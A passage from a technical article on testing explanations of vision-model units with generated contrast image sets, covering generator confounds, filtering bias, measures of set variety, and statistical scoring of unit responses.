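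Labelled examples may work better. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model they tested, 16 example images with correct answers before each question. Its accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted expectations and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less, and they did not try this on a checker for contrast sets. For a vase test, the examples could be equal numbers of vases with and without flowers.

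### Confounds from the image model

A set can pass both of these checks and still contain a confound, because the text-to-image model fills in every detail the prompt leaves out. For example, when Li and colleagues prompted their generator for "a person wearing a tie", the images almost always showed a man.

Suppose the unit is a tie detector's score, and the hypothesis is that it relies on office settings. Ten prompts ask for a person wearing a tie in an office, and ten ask for a person wearing a tie on a beach. The detector actually ignores the setting but adds 0.5 to the score if the person is a man. The image model draws men in 90% of the office pictures and 50% of the beach pictures. (These numbers are invented.)

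| | Men | Women | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 9 pictures at 0.80 | 1 picture at 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Beach | 5 pictures at 0.80 | 5 pictures at 0.30 | 0.55 |

The formula for confounds in freely written prompts applies here too:

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

If a score above 0.60 counts as high, 14 of the 20 pictures match the prediction, so a completely false hypothesis gets a predictiveness score of 0.70. Every picture shows what its prompt asked for, and the prompts differ only in the setting.

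The image model can also alter the background when the tested attribute is a person's gender. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared images from prompts that differed only in the words indicating gender, and found that the surrounding objects and layout changed too. In one example, the musical instruments around the person were different. A unit that appears to respond to women in such a test could therefore be responding to the instruments.

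An unrequested change is a confound only if it varies systematically with the requested one. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, give the example of a small child lounging with a remote in his hand. Changing "remote" to "toy" can also change the child's face, clothes and background. If these changes are random, they only add noise, but if children with toys tend to appear in brighter rooms, for example, brightness is a confound.

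To find such differences, someone who doesn't know which set each image came from can answer the same questions about all 20, such as whether there is a person, whether the person is a man, and whether the scene is indoors. The share of images with each property should be close in the two sets, but how close depends on the unit. If a researcher can tolerate a false gap of 0.05 and thinks no background factor changes the score by more than 0.5, the shares may differ by at most 0.10, or one image in ten.

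A significance test is the wrong way to check whether the two sets are balanced. One set has nine men and the other has five, and this imbalance produces the entire gap of 0.20. Fisher's exact test nevertheless gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, which many researchers would read as no difference.

Nobody can list every background factor in advance, so it helps to look for unexpected ones too. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, which does this automatically. A language model uses image captions to propose differences between two sets, and CLIP ranks the proposals. For a good contrast set, the tested attribute should rank first, and any other high-ranking difference is a possible confound. VisDiff can miss differences, and the paper advises against using it without a person to interpret the results.

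Once the researcher knows about the imbalance, the simplest fix is to specify gender in the prompts, with five men and five women in each set. Both sets then average 0.55. The researcher could also remove the false gap using the existing pictures, by comparing men only with men and women only with women. But the office set has only one woman, so the comparison between women would depend on a single office picture.

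### Whether SAIA notices faulty images

Li and colleagues ran two experiments to test how well SAIA handles image generator failures. In the first, they replaced the prompt with an empty string in half of SAIA's image requests, so the generator produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, either while testing hypotheses or while reviewing its conclusion.

Unrelated pictures are probably the easiest fault to notice, because each one is obviously wrong, yet SAIA missed the problem in a fifth of the trials. The fault in the tie example is visible only to someone who counts the men in both sets, because no single picture is wrong.

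The other experiment used an artificial tie detector that relies on a man wearing the tie. Li and colleagues changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA correctly identified the reliance at all five levels, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men.

This makes sense, because if nearly every picture shows a man, nearly every picture scores high and there is no evidence that gender is the cause. SAIA could still discover the cause at 100%, since the substitution affected only the phrase "a person" and the agent was free to ask for a woman.

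The result is encouraging but covers only one kind of bias. The generator favoured men equally in every setting, so the bias could slow the agent down but not make offices look important. A harder test would change "a person" to "a man" in 90% of office prompts and 50% of beach prompts, then count how often SAIA concludes that the detector relies on offices.

### Why unusual combinations fail most often

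The images that best separate two hypotheses show one attribute without another that usually appears with it, such as men with ties on beaches or women with ties in offices. An image model's training data probably contains few photographs of either.

Lei and colleagues measured how much less accurately text-to-image models draw rare pairs of concepts than common ones. They took 113 rare pairs from an earlier dataset, made a common counterpart for each, and had ten open models draw both. A vision-language model then scored each picture from 0 to 1 on whether it contained both concepts in the right relationship. All ten models scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs.

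The main benchmark, with its altered natural laws, was much harder. These are the scores for five of the models, with the last three columns covering the main benchmark:

| Image model | Common pair | Rare pair | Ordinary law | Altered law, outcome stated | Same, with key nouns replaced by descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Z-image | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
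| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Show-o2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The scores for rare pairs are the better guide for contrast sets, which seldom need scenes with altered physical laws, such as sideways gravity. Judging by those scores, most unusual combinations should come out right, but noticeably fewer than ordinary ones. The scores for altered laws are also low partly because Lei and colleagues set them to zero whenever the model had failed the ordinary version of the scene.

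Some of the drop may come from the scoring model. When one vision-language model scored images from the commercial generator Nano Banana Pro, altering the law lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.67. When another model scored the same images, the score fell only from 0.93 to 0.76. Both models also agreed less with people on the altered scenes than they did overall.

In the experiment reported in the last column, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions. All ten models improved, by 0.01 to 0.09, presumably because the descriptions avoid the usual associations of a familiar name. A prompt for a contrast set could likewise describe "a tall ceramic vessel with a narrow neck" instead of naming a vase. Both sets should then use the same description, because it may produce a different kind of vase than the word "vase" would.

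The pass rate also depends on the kind of attribute being changed. Of the images that Wang and colleagues made to contradict expectations, about 90% of those with an unusual colour or sign shape passed the human check, compared with 38.5% of those with unusual spatial arrangements and 36.4% of those with unusual numbers of legs. At these rates, getting ten usable images would take about 11 attempts for colour and 27 for legs. Some of the rejected images were blurred or ambiguous, so not all of these failures are reversions to the usual arrangement.

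Image models also have trouble with some individual concepts. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that generators draw too rarely or too often. They took captioned photographs, generated a new image from each caption, and used a sparse autoencoder to measure 32,000 visual concepts in both. For each concept *k*, they calculated

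*δ*(*k*) = *σ*(average strength in generated images − average strength in photographs),

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both. They called a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds and palm trees. The study used four fairly old generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), so newer ones may have different gaps.

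A generator can distort a contrast test by leaving out, keeping or adding the wrong objects. If the tested attribute is a bird feeder and the generator leaves it out of the high set, the gap between the high and low sets shrinks. The gap also shrinks if the attribute is flowers and they remain in the low set. If the generator adds palm trees to every beach, a unit that detects palm trees will appear to detect beaches.

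A researcher can often avoid the hardest combinations. To separate "holds flowers" from "stands indoors", tulips on a garden table work as well as orchids on a glacier and are much easier to generate. If the image generator keeps failing to produce a necessary combination, the researcher hasn't tested the two hypotheses against each other, even if the other images turn out well.

### How filtering can bias a set

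Discarding images that fail a check usually helps, but the checker's mistakes then affect which images the unit is tested on. This is most dangerous when the checker makes the same mistakes as the model under test.

Suppose we are testing whether CLIP's score for "vase" depends on flowers. Pictures of vases with flowers score 0.80. Another 20 pictures, all drawn correctly, show vases holding paintbrushes. CLIP gives ten of these 0.80 and the other ten 0.30, because without flowers it only sometimes recognises a vase. The paintbrush pictures average 0.55, so the true gap between the two sets is 0.25.

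Suppose the researcher also uses CLIP to screen the images and discards any with a vase score below 0.50. This removes the ten pictures that CLIP failed to recognise, which were the evidence that it relies on flowers. The low set then averages 0.80, and the gap is zero.

Filtering can also create a gap. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on how bright the colours are, at 0.80 for bright pictures and 0.30 for dull ones. Half of the pictures in each set are bright, so the gap is zero. But if the checker treats bright colours as a sign of flowers, it will reject dull flower pictures for lacking flowers and bright paintbrush pictures for containing them. Only bright flower pictures and dull paintbrush pictures remain, which raises the gap to 0.50.

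Le and colleagues faced this problem with a dataset of image pairs based on captions that differ in one noun. For each pair of captions, they generated 100 pairs of images, then used CLIP to remove poor matches and help choose the best of the rest. They therefore considered CLIP unsuitable for one of their main tests, matching these images with their captions, and reported its results only in an appendix. They still included CLIP in a second comparison of matching scores, though much the same objection applies there.

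The filter also let many faulty images through. When people chose which of the two captions better fitted each selected image, they picked the right one for 79.1% of the images made from original captions but only 67.3% of those made from altered ones. They preferred the original caption for 18.4% of the images made from altered captions.

Using a different model as the checker removes the most direct form of circularity, but the two models' errors may still be correlated because both may have learned the same associations from similar photographs. One way to find out is to have people check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected images. If the good images that the checker rejected are mostly of one kind, such as vases in dim light, the sample should show it.

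Whoever decides which images to discard should not know the unit's responses. SAIA can see each image's score when it decides whether to ignore the image as faulty. It could therefore be more likely to ignore images whose scores contradict its hypothesis, though Li and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

### Generated images and real photographs

Generated images may also affect a unit because they look generated. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that models for searching images by text tend to rank AI-generated images above real ones. The study used generated and real images with similar content, so that a better match to the search text could not explain the preference.

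Classifier outputs seem less sensitive to whether an image is generated or photographed. Kopf and colleagues found that generated images got slightly higher responses than photographs of the same class, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. A neuron inside the network that detects smooth textures or soft lighting could react much more strongly to the difference.

If one set consists of photographs, or if only one set has gone through an editing program, the effect of synthetic appearance does not cancel out when the two sets are compared. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by regenerating their ordinary images with the same Gemini models that produced the altered ones, and by reducing all images to the same size.

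One set can look more artificial than the other. A generator may draw tulips in a vase almost perfectly but leave odd textures where knitting needles meet the rim. The low set, which shows the needles, would then contain more flaws, and a unit that responds weakly to flawed images would appear to rely on flowers. People who check the content of the images can also rate their realism, and the researcher can compare the realism ratings of the two sets.

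The wording of the prompts also affects how closely generated images resemble photographs. Kopf and colleagues tried five prompt templates with two generators and found that images from the most detailed template most closely matched photographs of single objects. Close-up prompts suited collections of objects, while a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes. A researcher can choose the template that best matches the photographs the unit normally processes, as long as both prompt sets use it.

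A unit may still respond differently to real flowers than to generated ones. Where suitable photographs exist, the researcher can score some with the attribute and some without it, as Li and colleagues did for CLIP and YOLOv8.

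## How varied the generated sets are

The vase detector described by Li and colleagues requires both flowers and a home setting. If a researcher tests it only on pictures of kitchens, the hypothesis that it relies on flowers passes perfectly, and a hundred more kitchens would not reveal that flowers make no difference in a garden. A hypothesis that holds in kitchens, gardens and museums has better support because it had more chances to fail.

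### Variety, coverage and balance

*Variety* is how much the images in a set differ from one another. *Coverage* is how many of the conditions relevant to the claim appear. *Balance* is whether the high and low sets contain the same conditions in the same proportions. A test can do well on one and badly on another:

| Where the vases stand | Variety | Indoors and outdoors covered? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
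| Ten similar kitchens in each set | Low | No | Yes |
| Ten very different rooms in each set | High | No | Yes |
| Five similar kitchens and five similar gardens in each set | Fairly low | Yes | Yes |
| High set in ten different rooms, low set in ten different outdoor places | High | Yes, but only between them | No |

The last design looks the most varied and is the only one in which the setting could produce a false gap. The first two can give a sound result, but only about indoor vases.

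### Measuring a set

The simplest measure of variety is average pairwise similarity. A model such as CLIP turns each of the *n* prompts or images into a vector *v*, and the researcher averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

average similarity = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ), summed over pairs with *i* < *j*.

A lower average means more variety, but the average hides how the differences are arranged. Friedman and Dieng's *Vendi score* takes this into account. It puts all the similarities into an *n* × *n* table *K*, with ones on the diagonal, and computes the eigenvalues *λ* of *K*/*n*. These add up to 1 and show how the set is spread over independent directions. The score is

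Vendi = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ).

It is 1 if all the items are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common, so it works roughly as a count of different items.

A third measure is coverage, which does not use vectors. The researcher lists the background factors, makes one cell for each combination of their values, and counts the cells that contain at least one image.

Here are all three for two invented sets of four images, with setting as the only background factor:

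| Set | Average similarity | Vendi score | Settings filled, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical kitchens and two identical gardens | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A kitchen, a garden, a museum and a beach | 0.33 | 3.5 | 4 |

The two sets have the same average pairwise similarity, 1/3, but different Vendi scores. In the first set, two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have 0. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of exactly 2. In the second set, every pair has a similarity of 1/3. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives a score of about 3.5.

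Real similarities are much higher, so the numbers need a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Ten prompts that all had a similarity of 0.7 to each other would have a Vendi score of only 3.2, even if they described ten different scenes. A contrast set has the same problem because every prompt mentions a vase. One reasonable baseline is the score for ten pictures generated from a single prompt, and another is the score for ten scenes that a person chose to be different.

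The cells can also measure balance. If *h* and *l* are the shares of the high and low sets that fall in each cell, then

imbalance = ½ Σ |*h* − *l*|, summed over cells.

When the high set has eight kitchen images and two garden images, and the low set has four kitchen images and six garden images, the imbalance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Four of the ten images in one set would have to change setting to match the other set.

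It makes sense to use both cells and vectors to measure variety. Cells cover only the listed factors. Vectors can pick up other differences, but they don't show whether those differences matter. For example, a set can get a high Vendi score from a mixture of art styles even if every vase stands in a kitchen.

### Different prompts, same scene

These three prompts have few words in common:

- Red tulips in a glass vase on a sunny kitchen table
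- A clear vase of scarlet tulips, morning light, farmhouse kitchen
- Crimson blooms in a crystal vessel beside the breakfast dishes

All three describe nearly the same picture and would fill one cell. A check for duplicate strings would find nothing wrong.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tried to count different answers rather than different wordings. They treat two answers as equivalent unless someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are therefore equivalent. Given *k* answers, each assigned to an equivalence class *c*, the measure is the number of classes:

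distinct = |{*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ}|.

Standard measures of text similarity differed from people's judgments of equivalence, so Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining 100 was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. A contrast set could use a simpler definition, in which two prompts are equivalent if they fill the same cell.

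Prompts that describe different scenes can still produce similar images, because an image model may add the same unrequested detail to all of them. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents CompCon, which finds such details by giving two image models the same prompts. A vision-language model lists what appears in one model's images but not the other's. A language model then describes the kind of prompt that triggers the difference, writes more prompts of that kind, and refines the description based on the results. The image model PixArt tended to draw wet streets for prompts about sadness and solitude, and older men for prompts about traditional professions.

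Ten varied prompts about lonely people might all produce images of wet streets. If this happens equally in both sets, it isn't a confound, but the test covers only scenes with wet streets. Researchers should measure variety and coverage in the images as well as the prompts. Using a second image model for half of the scenes could help, as long as the same model produces both images of a matched scene. CompCon would miss any detail that both models add.

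### How much language models repeat themselves

A language model asked to write ten prompts may repeat the same few scenes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so splitting the prompt writing between two models may add less variety than expected.

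Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these figures exaggerate the repetition. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8 in the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

Labelling the ideas directly avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Of the 36 other comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this result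 is close to a worst case.

NoveltyBench found strong repetition across many kinds of request. When given the same request ten separate times, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Small models repeated themselves less, and Llama 3.2-1B gave 6.7. Paraphrasing the request or telling the model to be original helped only a little. Keeping the earlier answers in the model's context and asking for a different one worked much better, and brought three large models to about the variety of eight human writers.

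This is encouraging for SAIA, which requests all 20 prompts at once, so the language model can see the scenes it has already used. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared single requests with lists by collecting 50 answers to each question. These are averages for a model picked at random from 18 open ones:

| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Quality, out of 10 |
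|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two at a time | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Newer commercial models did about as well with lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave 24 to 27 distinct answers out of 50 when answers were pooled from repeated lists of about seven. Much of the repetition was probably between lists, since a model had no access to its earlier lists when it started a new one. SAIA also starts a new list in each round, so its second test may reuse scenes from the first.

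However, quality fell towards the end of a list, and on another set of questions, listed answers were about two-thirds shorter than single answers. Short image prompts are a particular problem because they leave more of the scene for the image model to fill in.

The repetition may come from how developers train these models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Repeated details can also come from specific training data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

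*Verbalized sampling* is meant to avoid this bias. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. Liu and colleagues found it no better than asking for a list. They scored each method by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total. With 50 answers from GPT-4o, a plain list scored 11.0%, while two versions of verbalized sampling scored 8.7% and 7.3%. With Llama 8B, the scores were 10.0%, 9.2% and 9.1%, in the same order. Both models are fairly old, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

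Asking for originality can also raise a measure of variety without adding many ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank, which is closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. A prompt writer given the same instruction might produce stranger kitchens rather than more kinds of setting.

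### Giving the model a list of attributes

A more direct approach is to tell the language model what each item should contain. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, introduced AttrPrompt for generating text to train topic classifiers. With a simple request for news on a topic, about 68% of ChatGPT's articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa. AttrPrompt works as follows:

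1. ChatGPT suggests attributes that matter for the task, such as subtopic, location, style and length, and possible values for each. A person selects the best ones.
2. ChatGPT checks values that depend on the topic and drops any that also fit a similar topic. For example, the effect of tariffs on manufacturers fits "international business" as well as "economy".
3. A program draws a random combination of values and inserts it into the request.

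The average similarity between texts changed like this:

| Dataset | Same topic, simple request | Same topic, AttrPrompt | Same topic, real text | Different topics, simple request | Different topics, AttrPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| StackExchange | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

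Texts on the same topic became more varied in all four datasets, though still less varied than real text. In the first two datasets, texts on different topics became more alike, possibly because all topics now used the same locations or styles. This combination is a mixed result for training data but would be useful in a contrast set, because the high and low sets should each be varied but differ from each other only in the tested attribute.

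A check like the one in step 2 could also remove settings that suggest the tested attribute, such as the florist's window, from both sets.

A program should draw the values, because a language model asked to vary the setting at random might name a kitchen most of the time, even if it can list 50 other places. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes this problem, and in one of the paper's example prompts, a model is told that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *DeepPersona* (2025), which generates fictional people, draws age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables to avoid the language model's defaults.

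### What SAIA's diversity figures measure

Li and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.073 between SAIA's hypotheses, against 0.094 for a baseline. These figures don't measure how varied SAIA's test images are. For each artificial detector, they collected every hypothesis the agent proposed over all rounds, averaged the similarity of all pairs of CLIP text vectors, and then averaged the results over the detectors.

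The baseline is the average similarity between the correct descriptions of all 130 detectors, which cover objects from buses to wine glasses. It doesn't come from another agent or another way of writing prompts. Hypotheses about a single vase detector were less alike than these descriptions, even though they all concern vases. Differences in length or phrasing may help explain this.

An agent that proposes varied hypotheses is more likely to think of the right attribute, but it could still test them all using only kitchen scenes. Li and colleagues aim for varied test prompts but give no measure of how varied they are.

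### What more variety costs

Every background factor that affects the unit adds noise when it varies. If a factor has two values that differ in their effect on the response by *s*, and a share *p* of the images has the first value, the factor adds

*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)

to the variance within a set. A test that uses only kitchens has *p* = 1 for setting, so setting adds nothing. Suppose that setting, light and viewpoint each change the response by 0.20, and each image gets its values by an independent coin toss. Together they add 3 × 0.20² × 0.25 = 0.03 to the variance. With ten images per set, that alone gives the gap a standard error of about 0.08.

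Pushing for variety can also make the prompts drift away from what the test is about. By the ninth or tenth prompt, a language model may write about an urn, an umbrella stand or a vase in a painting. The low set is probably more at risk, since it is easier to name ten kinds of flower than ten believable things to put in a vase.

Drift in only one of the two sets is a confound. If odd vessels score 0.60 below ordinary vases and appear in three of the ten low images but none of the high images, they create a false gap of 0.18 between the sets' average scores.

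### Varied scenes that match

Matched pairs of prompts avoid most of this trade-off. The scenes can differ as much as the researcher likes without unbalancing the sets, and much of the added noise cancels within each pair. Matching also limits drift, because the program, not the language model, specifies the vessel and setting.

Coverage still has to fit the budget. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations, or 162 images for a complete test. But nine scenes are enough to include every *pair* of values:

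| Setting | Light | View | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Sunlight | Close-up | Glass |
| Kitchen | Lamplight | From above | Ceramic |
| Kitchen | Grey daylight | From a distance | Metal |
| Garden | Sunlight | From above | Metal |
| Garden | Lamplight | From a distance | Glass |
| Garden | Grey daylight | Close-up | Ceramic |
| Museum | Sunlight | From a distance | Ceramic |
| Museum | Lamplight | Close-up | Metal |
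| Museum | Grey daylight | From above | Glass |

The list covers only 9 of the 81 cells but needs 18 images, two fewer than SAIA's self-evaluation. It can reveal a unit that responds to flowers in kitchens but not in gardens, although with three pairs per setting, only a large difference would stand out. It could miss a unit that responds to flowers only in glass vases in sunlit gardens, because the list doesn't include that combination.

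The table controls only what the prompts ask for, so the image model may still draw every garden as the same patio. After generation, someone should fill in the table again from the pictures and regenerate both images of any pair that doesn't match its assigned cell.

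## Turning unit responses into a verdict

Once the pictures exist, the unit gives each of them a number, and the researcher has to decide whether the numbers support the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit responds more strongly to vases with flowers in them, and the test images get these invented scores:

| Set | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| High (flowers) | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.34 | 0.70 |
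| Low (other contents) | 0.79, 0.63, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.11 | 0.40 |

The flower pictures tend to score higher, but the two sets' scores overlap. Published methods would summarise these scores differently, and each summary omits some information.

### What each score measures

The predictiveness score of Li and colleagues needs a threshold *τ* that separates strong responses from weak ones:

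predictiveness = (high images above *τ* + low images at or below *τ*) / all images.

With *τ* at 0.50, eight high images and three low images are above the threshold. The score is (8 + 7)/20 = 0.75. It ignores how far each image is from the threshold, so a low image at 0.55 counts against the hypothesis as much as one at 0.79.

CoSy has no low set. It compares *m* generated pictures of the concept with *n* control photographs, and Kopf and colleagues give two scores for the comparison. One is the AUC (the area under a curve used to judge classifiers), which equals the chance that a random concept image outscores a random control photograph:

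AUC = (pairs in which the concept image scores higher) / (*m* × *n*).

The other is a standardised difference between the averages:

mean difference = (average of concept images − average of controls) / (standard deviation of controls).

Suppose the responses to ordinary photographs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The ten flower pictures then have an AUC of 0.98 and a mean difference of 3.3. The vases *without* flowers also score fairly high, with an AUC of 0.77 and a mean difference of 1.3, because random photographs are an easy comparison.

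The AUC depends only on the order of the responses, so it is 1 whenever every concept image scores higher than every photograph, whatever the margin. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that it often reached 1, so their labelling method ranks concepts by average response instead. Ties are another problem, because a feature from a sparse autoencoder is exactly 0 on most images. The formula that Kopf and colleagues print counts a tie as 0. If a feature is 0 on 90% of both sets and its other responses are distributed the same way in each, that formula gives about 0.1, whereas the usual convention of counting a tie as half gives 0.5.

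SIEVE, the method of Ji and colleagues, uses an activation rate:

activation rate = (generated images above *T*) / (all generated images),

where *T* is the level that only the top 1% of photographs exceed. Here *T* is about 0.55 and the rate is 0.80. The rate leaves out the low set entirely.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, switch on one learned feature in a model's image encoder, feed the encoder a blank white image, and have the attached language model describe what it sees. To check a description, they generate *N* pictures of it and compute a synthetic activation score, which is the average response:

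synthetic activation score = (1/*N*) Σ *r*ᵢ.

The average in the example is 0.70, but a unit that responds at 0.70 to everything would get the same score. The average also depends on the scale of the unit's responses, which makes it hard to compare across models. With one way of writing descriptions, the score was 0.364 for features from the Gemma 3 encoder and 0.183 for features from InternVL3, although the AUCs were nearly equal (0.79 and 0.78).

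Converting responses to percentiles puts all units on one scale. An image's percentile is the share of natural photographs it outscores. In the example, a response of 0.70 is above 99.9% of the photographs, and 0.40 is above about 91%. Averaging the percentiles of the concept images gives the AUC again.

All these formulas take one number per image, but many units produce a number for each position in the image. Kopf et al. and Ferrando et al. average over the positions. If a neuron responds at 1.0 to flowers and at 0 elsewhere, an image scores 0.2 when flowers fill a fifth of it and 0.6 when they fill three-fifths, so the score depends on the size of the flowers as well as their presence. Taking the maximum over positions would give both images 1.0, but a single stray response could then determine an image's score.

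### Choosing the threshold

A badly placed threshold can hide a real effect. If flowers raise a unit's score from 0.60 to 0.90, a threshold of 0.50 puts all 20 pictures above the line, and the predictiveness score is 0.5. The choice also matters in the main example:

| Threshold | High images above | Low images above | Predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 5 | 0.70 |
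| 0.50 | 8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

Picking 0.65 after looking at this table would be a mistake. If a hypothesis is useless, the high and low images fall in random order, and *some* threshold will still give at least 15 matches out of 20 in about 8% of tests, compared with about 2% for a threshold fixed beforehand.

Li and colleagues' definition does not specify a threshold. One option that requires no tuning is the cutoff for the top 1% of photographs, but it can be too low when the unit responds to vases in general. Another is the median of the 20 test scores, which always puts half of the images on each side and so suits two sets of equal size. In the example, the median gives 0.80. A researcher who studies many units can also tune the threshold on some and report results for the others. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen,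 Yan and Weng (2025) tuned the threshold on a random 5% of their units and reported results for the other 95%.

### Whether chance could produce the result

Fifteen matches out of 20 might be luck. If a coin flip decided whether each picture matched the prediction, 15 or more would match about 2% of the time.

Fisher's exact test gives a less impressive answer. It takes as given that 11 of the 20 pictures scored above the threshold. It then asks how often at least eight of those 11 would be in the high set if someone handed out ten "high" and ten "low" labels at random. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the probability is

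[C(10,8) C(10,3) + C(10,9) C(10,2) + C(10,10) C(10,1)] / C(20,11) = 5,860 / 167,960 ≈ 0.035.

The two calculations differ because coin flips can give any number of matches from 0 to 20, while Fisher's test allows only odd numbers here. With 11 strong responses in total, moving one from the low set to the high set always adds two matches, so 14 and 16 are impossible. The probability is spread over fewer outcomes, so the chance of exactly 15 matches is 3.2% under Fisher's test, compared with 1.5% for coin flips.

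The 0.035 is one-sided because it counts only results in the predicted direction. Adding the equally strong results in the opposite direction, such as three high images and eight low ones above the threshold, doubles it to 0.07. The one-sided figure is fair if the researcher committed to the direction in advance. If they would also have reported that flowers *lower* the score, the right figure is 0.07.

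Coin flips are a reasonable model only when the sets are the same size. Suppose a test has 15 high images and five low ones, and the unit responds strongly to all 20. That also makes 15 matches, so the coin calculation still gives 2%. Fisher's test gives a probability of 1 because the unit doesn't distinguish the sets.

Both calculations discard information by reducing each score to "above" or "below". A t-test on the 20 original scores gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.004, and a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, gives one below 0.01. With so few images, it makes sense to report the predictiveness score because it is easy to understand, but to base the test on the original scores.

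Matched prompts need a test that compares the two pictures within each pair. If flowers made no difference, each picture in a pair would be equally likely to score higher. The flower picture would score higher in all of ten pairs with probability 1/1,024, and in at least nine with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. With only four pairs, it would score higher in all of them with probability 1/16, or about 6%, so four pairs cannot reach the usual 5% significance level.

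### Counting prompts instead of pictures

A text-to-image model draws a different picture each time it gets the same prompt. Using several pictures per prompt keeps one bad drawing from deciding the prompt's result and shows how much of the variation comes from the drawing rather than the scene. SAIA's image tool draws one picture per prompt by default, but its documentation shows the agent how to repeat a prompt five times and average the scores.

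However, pictures from one prompt are not independent evidence, because they share a setting, lighting and usually a composition. Kopf and colleagues found an average CLIP similarity of 0.89 between pictures that SDXL generated from the same detailed prompt, compared with 0.72 between such pictures and photographs of the same class.

Suppose a unit's average response varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of *s*ₚ, and from picture to picture within a prompt with a standard deviation of *s*ᵢ. With *P* prompts and *k* pictures of each, the standard error of the set's average is

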